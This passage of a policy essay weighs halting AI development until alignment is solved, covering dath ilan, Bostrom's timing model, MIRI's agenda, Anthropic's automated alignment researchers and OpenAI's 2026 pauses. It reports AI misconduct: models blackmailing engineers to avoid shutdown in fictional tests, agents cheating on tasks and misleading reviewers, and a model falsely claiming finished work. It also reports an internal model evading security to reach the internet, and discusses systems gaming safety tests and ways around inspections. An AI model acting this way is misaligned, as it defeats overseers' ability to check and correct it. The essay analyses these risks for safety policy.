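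He also dismissed Omohundro's argument that AI systems would seek power, arguing that it applies mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength. That reply is weak, because resources and self-protection help with many goals even when there are no rivals. A Nanny would also have explicit instructions to prevent anything that might stop it from doing its job. If its designers made a serious mistake, they would have deliberately built the kind of system that premise 5 warns about, one that nobody can correct.

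### Dath ilan

Yudkowsky has also imagined a society that halts successfully, called dath ilan. He first described it in an April Fools' Day post, written as if he had come from there, and later used it in his stories. It shows in some detail what he thinks a serious halt might involve, though as fiction it is no evidence that one would work.

A few generations before the main story, the head of the Keepers, a group whose job is to think about dangerous ideas, meets the nine leading legislators in secret. They then call a closed emergency session of 324 representatives and tell them that civilisation must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving. It will slow or halt several major technologies and accept far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered. About a fifth of the most intelligent people, in that generation and later ones, will appear to burn out or retire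 but will actually work on a secret project under maximum security. The leaders withhold their reasons from the representatives because explaining them would add to the risk.

Most citizens never learn what the danger is, though Yudkowsky has hinted that it is AI. In his mock confession, he recalls that computer technology stalled about ten years before he left, and that people openly discussed the theory of self-modifying agents but nobody mentioned advanced machine intelligence.

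A halt on this model requires agreement, secrecy, surveillance, patience and a great deal of talent. Agreement is essential, but only among those who could build the dangerous system. As long as building it takes an enormous data centre, a few companies and governments would have to agree, and everyone else would only need to tolerate the decision. Some monitoring is also essential, because nobody would keep to a halt for long without knowing whether the others did. Watching chips and data centres, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, is much less intrusive than watching the whole population, but it would no longer be enough if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

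Secrecy about the reasons seems unnecessary, and it would be dangerous. Citizens who don't know why a technology is forbidden can't judge whether the ban is still needed, or whether their leaders are using it for some other purpose. One of Yudkowsky's characters realises that corrupt Keepers could be steering the whole civilisation. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted any project in the middle of a takeoff to contact only the Singularity Institute's adviser, partly for fear of a global panic, but in 2023 he explained his reasons for wanting a halt in a magazine. The case for secrecy is stronger for particular technical results that would help somebody build the dangerous system.

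If friendliness takes decades to solve, patience is essential. The research is essential too, because a halt during which nobody learns anything useful only postpones the danger. It is unclear whether the work needs a fifth of the most able people, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Yudkowsky also made waiting much less harmful in dath ilan than it would be in reality. Only about a hundred people there die permanently each year. Everyone else goes into cold storage at death, and prediction markets put the chance of eventually reviving them at 97%. The inhabitants therefore think they lose very little by delaying fifty years. On Earth, nobody has ever revived a frozen person, so the deaths that occur during a halt count against it.

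### A test for halting or proceeding

A simple test ignores those deaths at first and compares only the chances that humanity survives. Let *p*₀ be the risk of an AI catastrophe if developers carry on, and *p*₁ the risk if they halt for *T* years and then resume. Let *h* be the yearly risk of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic. Halting is better if

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *h*)^*T* > 1 − *p*₀

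The right-hand side is the chance of surviving the AI without a halt. The left-hand side is the chance of surviving *T* years of other dangers and then surviving the AI at the lower risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the halt lasts 20 years and *h* is 0.002, or 0.2% a year. The chance of getting through the halt is then about 96%.

| Risk from AI without a halt | Risk from AI after the halt | Survival with the halt | Survival without it |
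|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 86.5% | 80% |
| 5% | 4% | 92.2% | 95% |

The halt passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second, because it has to make up for the roughly 4% chance of some other disaster during the wait. If the starting risk from AI is 20%, the halt must reduce it to below about 16.7%, and if the starting risk is 5%, to below about 1.1%. If the starting risk is less than 3.9%, a 20-year halt fails even if it makes the AI perfectly safe. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore disagree about a halt because one puts the present risk at 3% and the other at 20%.

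The test assumes that a friendly AI would remove the other dangers. If it wouldn't, humanity would face them with or without a halt, and any reduction in the risk from AI would justify waiting. But existing AI systems might make the wait more dangerous, for example by helping people design weapons. *p*₁ must also include the chance that somebody breaks the halt.

The same approach can show how long to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs improvements in safety against the other dangers that build up during the wait. With the figures above and a remaining AI risk of 10%, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

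Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, because they expect to die anyway. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because a technique that made a reckless launch somewhat safer could persuade such people to go ahead.

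The test leaves out the people who die during the wait and everything an AI might do for those who live. It also leaves out the chance that the halt never ends or helps a tyranny take hold. Someone who thinks either outcome would be as bad as extinction can multiply the left-hand side by the chance of avoiding both. In the case where the halt cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, a chance of more than about 7.5% that either outcome happens would reverse the result.

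### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) bases his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on these deaths. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the probability that the AI kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

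(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A third choice is to halt and wait until the launch is safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, and his formula then gives the best time to launch. The waits below come from putting sample values into that formula.

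| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

If the starting risk is 50% and safety improves very slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile, because most people would die before the improvement made much difference. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. A long wait makes sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is extremely high.

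The reason for these results is clearer if the formula is put another way. People should keep waiting as long as

*s* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Here *p* is the current risk of a launch and *s* is the rate at which it is falling. The annual chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (about 0.07%). The left-hand side is the safety gained by waiting. The right-hand side is the chance that someone who would have survived the launch dies before it, less a small allowance for the time lived in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105, and people should launch as soon as the risk reaches 18.6%, however high it was at first.

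Someone who cared only about whether humanity survived would be far more patient. They would weigh each year of waiting by the 0.2% risk of some other catastrophe, rather than the 2.5% risk that any one person dies. With the same progress in safety, the best time to launch would be when the risk of launching had fallen to about 1.9%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 31 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's model. Most of the difference comes from the choice of what to count as a loss, which AI research can't settle.

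Bostrom varies the model in several ways without overturning the result. If people care less about the distant future, they should wait longer, because a life of 1,400 years is worth less to them. A discount rate of 3% a year raises the wait from 9.4 years to about 11. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to under seven years. People who would rather keep the years they have than gamble on gaining many more should wait somewhat longer. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

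A medical breakthrough could matter more. If people became confident that other research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. One reader objected that Bostrom never considers how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could greatly change his conclusion. The possibility also gives supporters of a long halt a reason to fund research on ageing.

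In Bostrom's more detailed version of the argument, the timing of the pause matters as much as its length. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system, because they can study it directly and use it to help them. He therefore favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

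This plan depends on people being able to pause a finished superintelligence while they examine it, but according to premise 5, they can't. Bostrom's pause might work well if the last stage of development took years and the system stayed under control. If the system could improve itself within weeks, or escape, it would be impossible to pause by the time a pause was most useful.

His model of safety testing has the same weakness. In the model, a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so repeated testing tends to expose dangerous systems. But an unfriendly system that recognised the tests would pass nearly all of them.

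Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete case for going ahead. In his introduction to the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to analyse the effect on humanity's long-term survival, but left it out because the text was already so long. In a reply below the post, he added that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he holds it all things considered. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely.

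Some readers nevertheless took the paper as a recommendation. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary "so we should go for it", and added that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and called this abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and has more to gain from an early cure for ageing than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

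Other critics objected that an analysis that ignores future generations shouldn't guide a decision affecting the whole species. One answer is that real governments consider even fewer people's interests, since voters care little about people who won't be born for thousands of years, or even about foreigners alive today. That may describe politics accurately, but it doesn't show that governments should decide this way.

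### How a halt could become permanent

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong is a stronger argument against halting than his 97% figure, because it doesn't depend on a cure for ageing. One danger is that people keep extending the pause, because each time the date for resuming arrives, they may feel that one more year can't hurt. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, it suits them to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same interests will have replaced them.

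Competition would usually keep a halt from lasting too long, since somebody would lose patience and go ahead. A company that pauses while it has a lead can wait only until its rivals catch up, and Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months. An international ban could last much longer, but if everyone obeyed it, nobody would be left to resume the work after the ban had outlived its purpose. A more effective halt may therefore be harder to end. The agencies that enforce it may also be hard to disband, since they would need considerable power and might use it to move society in a totalitarian direction.

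Yudkowsky and Soares face this difficulty because their 2025 book calls for a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to make it safe. Under their treaty, people born much later would have to decide when it was safe to proceed. If those people never agreed, the halt would become a permanent ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to want.

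A halt could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If it stopped the training of new models but not work on chips and algorithms, developers could build far more capable systems as soon as it ended, without having learned from the ones in between. The risk after the halt, *p*₁ in the test, might then exceed the risk before it. Yudkowsky's falling limit on computing power would reduce this danger, but only while the limit remained in force.

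Halting too early is also risky. If people stop, see no benefit and decide that the warnings were foolish, they may refuse to stop again when it matters more. Stating the condition for resuming would help with both this risk and the risk of endless delay, because people would know what they were waiting for and could tell whether they were getting closer to it.

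## Whether friendliness can be solved while the systems are halted

A halt makes the next attempt safer only if people learn something useful while it lasts. Anthropic assumes they would. Scientific American reports that the company thinks an option to slow or pause frontier development would let alignment research keep up with the technology. Whether time would help depends on how people expect to solve the problem. Some want a theory before anyone builds a powerful system, some expect to learn from experiments on stronger and stronger models, and some would have AI systems do the research.

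### Theory before powerful systems

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and change itself. Its work on Löb's theorem and on corrigible systems belongs to this programme. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) presented the agenda as a set of problems that people must solve before they can build reliably aligned AI that is smarter than humans. A theory can apply to systems that nobody has built yet, and developing it requires no frontier models, so a halt would hardly slow this research.

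In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a project it kept mostly private. It hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training today's models by adjusting a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The new foundation for AI would make a system's thinking easier to inspect and align. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

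That verdict didn't cover agent foundations. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee still described the agent foundations team as a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to later work on agency. But by its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI thought alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that the research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and its main aim was now to persuade governments to halt.

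These judgements compare progress with a deadline. Soares gave the deadline as one reason for abandoning the 2017 project. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast put human-level general AI nine years away. A halt would remove the deadline, so MIRI can consistently believe both that its research failed and that more time would help. But the slow progress suggests that the halt would have to be long. After most of a decade of technical work, MIRI thought that people still understood vastly less than they would need to.

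According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The time gained by a halt would then help alignment only indirectly, and the halt would have to last until people had developed working intelligence enhancement, which is also very difficult.

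One reader of the update replied that hardly anyone had tried to solve the problem. The reader counted only 10 to 20 people who had developed original approaches, many of whom shared the same assumptions. The reader thought a solution might take ten years or much less, because scientific understanding can advance suddenly. For example, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light waves, before Einstein showed that their theories did not need it.

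Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the same episode in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* to warn that an entire field can be wrong for a long time. The physicists at least had experiments that the old theory couldn't easily explain, notably Michelson and Morley's in 1887. During a halt, researchers couldn't test a theory about superhuman AI this way, because they would have no superhuman AI to experiment on.

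### Experiments on existing models

Experimenters look for failures in a model, try to repair them, and apply what they learn to the next one. A halt would stop the supply of new models. If the most dangerous failures appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, researchers could study today's models for thirty years and never see them. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive, and methods that work on them may not work on stronger models.

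A ban on building new models needn't take away existing ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement to cap the computing power used in training might end, and expects that people could probably keep using systems at least as powerful as today's. The cap wouldn't freeze capability either, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models people could train under it.

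Researchers also have plenty left to learn from existing models. For example, they can't yet read a model's goals from its weights. They can find new problems by using old models in new ways. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which seems relevant to the attack on Hugging Face.

Work on weaker models has already taught researchers that a small flaw in training can spread through a model's behaviour, and that a few dozen or a few hundred good examples can sometimes reverse the damage. Other lessons haven't carried over. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, safety training on conversations didn't make the model safe when it worked as an agent. Earlier safety work also didn't prevent models across the industry from taking extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching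 Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this problem surfaced at Anthropic with the Claude 4 models, the first that the company assessed for alignment during training. A model that only answers questions has little opportunity to blackmail anyone, so tests of such models could easily have missed the problem.

Some reasoning models generate justifications for harmful answers and then give those answers, which Conitzer cites as an example of a failure that perhaps nobody clearly anticipated. Yet Yong and Bach could study it in fairly small models, and they found a fix that required few resources. Existing models may therefore be adequate for studying known failures but much less useful for discovering future ones.

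If so, a halt would bring the most progress in its early years. Suppose the risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year for five years, then stops falling because researchers have learned what they can from the existing models. The risk is then about 30%, and waiting longer would not by itself reduce it. Developers could continue by building a slightly stronger model, studying it, and stopping again. Finke envisages a similar process, in which the limit on computing power is raised gradually. Each step would have to be small enough for the lessons from the last model to apply to the next. The method would fail at the first model able to hide its failures, and nobody knows how many steps away that is.

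### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems that already exist could also do some of the research during a halt. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, the company asked whether models that now help to develop their successors could help to align them too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this in August on ten failures that researchers can already measure:

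| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately represents as false |
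| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model with open weights. They started from a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. Each agent described a proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

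On each benchmark, a new method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. A rise from 60 to 80 out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

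The best-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is direct evidence that some lessons carry over to somewhat bigger systems.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

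Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents could test and revise a method, but the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, which made the best proposal easy to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better, with more time and resources.

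In another 60 runs, half the teams of agents started from a human proposal and half chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers. That slightly overstates the result, because both groups had read the same human research. Of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy, 98% built on one known approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier work in a single trial, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from about 29% to 21%. The agents searched existing human ideas very efficiently, which is valuable but might not be enough for a problem that needs new ones.

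In another experiment, closer to what self-improvement would require, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the audit covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

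A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best, but they warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

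Anthropic's blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better, since an agent can't improve a score on a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May that much of alignment research has no score to improve. They call the difficult parts "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear standard of success and which people make systematic errors in judging. One such task is predicting from a model's performance on safe tests how it will behave when it could do serious harm. Another is combining many studies into a single estimate of the risk.

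The second task can go wrong even if nobody made a mistake in any of the studies. Suppose ten studies would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is false, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a million.

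People make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research by AI. Developers train the agents to produce work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as putting a test of a model's honesty in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model. Copies of one model have the same blind spots. Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

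None of this requires an agent to have a hidden aim, and current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

When a task is hard for people to check, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill transfers. But somebody would still have to judge the harder task to confirm that it had. Alternatively, people could break a difficult judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, and existing methods don't handle pieces of evidence that share sources of error.

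Chen and colleagues largely accept this argument. They chose failures that have benchmarks partly because results can then be scored without persuading a human reviewer, and they say their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability even if AI did the research on both. This is a reason to halt capability research while alignment catches up.

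A halt would also reduce the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects mistakes, but in alignment people might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. If nobody can release such a system, reviewers would have years to repeat the experiments and look for shared assumptions. They still couldn't observe how a superhuman system behaves, which is the best evidence for correcting errors.

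Conitzer objects to handing alignment research over to AI completely. He calls full automation a contradiction in terms, because building the final automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people did. If they got its goals wrong, they couldn't rely on anything it did afterwards. He doubts that people can do this last piece well without a clear idea of the outcomes they need to prevent. If self-improvement is going to start anyway, he thinks an automated alignment process is better than nothing, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football.

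The objection doesn't apply to the arrangement Chen and colleagues recommend, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. That arrangement would be easier to maintain during a halt, because researchers wouldn't have to keep pace with a self-improving system.

### What would count as a solution

Theorists hope for something like a proof, experimenters hope for a long record of success, and automated researchers would probably deliver an estimate of risk. Someone waiting for a proof might well refuse to accept either of the others. MIRI's condition for ending a halt is that humanity's knowledge has "drastically changed" and that people can keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. It concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. One reader of its strategy update worried that most people can't distinguish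 real progress in alignment from fake progress.

The best-known condition for resuming work comes from the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, gathered signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that scientists must first determine how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people (Fortune, 2025).

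The condition specifies who has to be convinced, but not what evidence should convince them. It also leaves open which scientists count, how many must agree, and how to measure public support. This vagueness is useful in a petition because people with different fears can all sign it, but governments deciding whether to lift a ban would need more definite criteria.

Conitzer took part in an attempt to write more definite conditions. At an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, the organisers asked his working group for concrete, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others, all sceptical about going ahead, spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet. Some of their conditions were fairly practical, such as making computer systems harder to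 attack. At the other extreme was a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. Somewhere in between was a guarantee that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes, which Conitzer thinks was a serious suggestion.

The participants had to clarify what they meant by recursive self-improvement, but Conitzer thinks they differed mainly because they imagined different results. Someone who expects a stronger version of today's AI will put cybersecurity first, while a condition about space probes makes sense only if AI might act on its own in the physical world. Conitzer isn't sure that anybody has thought much about which of these outcomes is likely, and he would want that clarified before anything else.

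The group also thought that several conditions were probably all necessary. That made conditions easy to add but hard to remove, so the list could grow without anyone having to agree. If governments adopted such a list, they might never be able to end the halt.

Dawn reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require agreed rules on what would trigger or lift it and who would oversee it. Finke sets out four qualities that a condition for lifting a pause should have. It should track the real danger, even though companies will try to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI may try to prevent anyone from meeting it. Governments should be able to verify it. It should leave them enough independence that they don't break the agreement, and it should preferably resemble something that has worked before. There is little precedent, because none of the arms-control and environmental treaties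 that Finke examined specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end.

Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, as some of Finke's ratings show:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| AI has caused no harmful incidents | Medium | High |
| Countries have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High |
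| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the rating for incidents seems generous. It can take time to find out who caused an incident, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could cause one deliberately. A lack of incidents with existing systems would also be weak evidence about stronger ones.

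Only the last condition addresses the friendliness problem directly. A council of experts could be appointed to judge whether it has been met, much as the Statement on Superintelligence implies. Finke points out that the council might weigh the risks differently from governments, or be more or less cautious, and that governments might refuse to join an agreement that gave it the final decision.

A specific test would leave less to opinion, but it could be too easy to pass. Finke cites a study in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A test that required only the first result would have approved the system.

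More testing wouldn't detect an unfriendly system that recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over. A condition for ending the halt would also need evidence about what happens inside the network. Finke discusses one candidate, which would require researchers to explain a capable model's outputs completely in concepts people can understand. There is no agreed, precise version of this requirement yet.

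Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation of AI, using only information from earlier generations. Researchers could test such a forecaster during a halt without building anything more powerful. For example, they could give it information about the models of 2024 and compare its predictions with what went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Repeated success would show that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, at least across the range already explored. Governments could then raise the limit a little and check whether the next forecast was also right.

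Finke doesn't recommend a particular test. Finke's plan would keep the limits for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the member countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Postponing the choice is sensible, given how little Conitzer's group could agree on. But if an extension also needs everyone's consent, a single country that wants to resume could end the limits by refusing to agree. According to the argument for halting first, the limits should stay until the members agree that somebody has met the condition, even though that makes a permanent halt more likely.

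## How a halt would be carried out and where it could fail

A condition for resuming work is useful only if someone can verify that the work has stopped. If a company kept training in secret, the halt would already have failed while a council of experts like the one Finke describes debated when to lift it. Governments or companies could try to stop large training runs, the use of a new model to build the next one, or all research towards superintelligence. Some of these activities would be much more visible to inspectors than others.

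### What inspectors could see

A large training run is the easiest target because it needs many specialised chips and a building with a very large electricity supply. Inspectors could count the chips, read the power meters and examine records of what the chips computed. A good AI chip of 2023 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If the limit for one run were 10^24 operations, a thousand of these chips would reach it in 29 days, a hundred in about nine months and ten in nearly eight years. Inspectors who knew the location of every group of a hundred chips would therefore miss few illegal runs.

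But a limit on training runs leaves other routes to improvement open. A company could fine-tune a model it already had, or let the model rewrite its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It could also keep each run just below the limit, or divide a large run among several buildings and report the parts as separate projects.

Stopping a new model from building its successor would address the self-improvement loop more directly, but outsiders could see almost no sign of a violation. A model that writes training code uses the same chips and electricity as one that answers customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector inside the company would have to read its logs to see which model did which task, and for what purpose.

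It is often unclear whether work is meant to improve safety or capability. A model that finds errors in the code that trains its successor may make the successor both safer and more capable. The older model could also keep building the successor while the new one was paused.

A halt on all research would close these gaps if people obeyed it, but it would be the hardest kind of halt to check. A better training method can begin as an idea on a whiteboard, and a first test may need only one computer. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, employment records, published papers and informants. They would also have to decide what counts as research towards superintelligence, since a method that makes existing models cheaper to run may also make larger ones possible.

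### MIRI's draft agreement

In the most complete plan for a halt, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and restrict dangerous AI research. People could keep using safe, current AI applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. These include misuse and geopolitical instability as well as misaligned AI, so solving friendliness might not be enough to end the halt.

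MIRI assumes that the two countries wouldn't trust each other, so verification is central to the agreement. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. A few months earlier, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He used historical arms-control agreements as models, but acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI from dangerous AI.

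That difficulty limits the comparison with arms control. Inspectors can get most of the information they need to verify an arms treaty by counting missiles, but a count of AI chips shows only what their owners could do with them, because the same chip can serve customers and, hours later, train a forbidden model.

Limits on research and limits on computing power partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Restricting research slows the algorithmic improvements that would otherwise let people build dangerous systems within the limit on computing power. The limit on computing power reduces what anyone could do with research that the inspectors missed. Both would fail if a major chip-making country stayed outside the coalition and supplied anyone who asked.

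MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of a possible agreement. Of the proposals and measures discussed here, the draft comes closest to a halt until friendliness is solved, and it goes much further than anything the AI companies did in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it also postponed its largest planned run of this training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that run started on 28 August, which ended the postponement. Six days later OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

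The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that the pause came after an internal model got around security measures and accessed the internet without authorisation. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

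Work on security also took people away from products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

It is unclear whether or when the September pause ended. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay dated 30 November, refers to the pause in the past tense and says it came "at a real competitive cost". Training has probably resumed, but the essay doesn't confirm this, give a restart date or explain what the company had to demonstrate first. OpenAI chose the condition for ending the pause and also judged whether that condition was met.

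### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's measures followed months of public argument about slowing down. In June 2026 the company called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier model development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with China.

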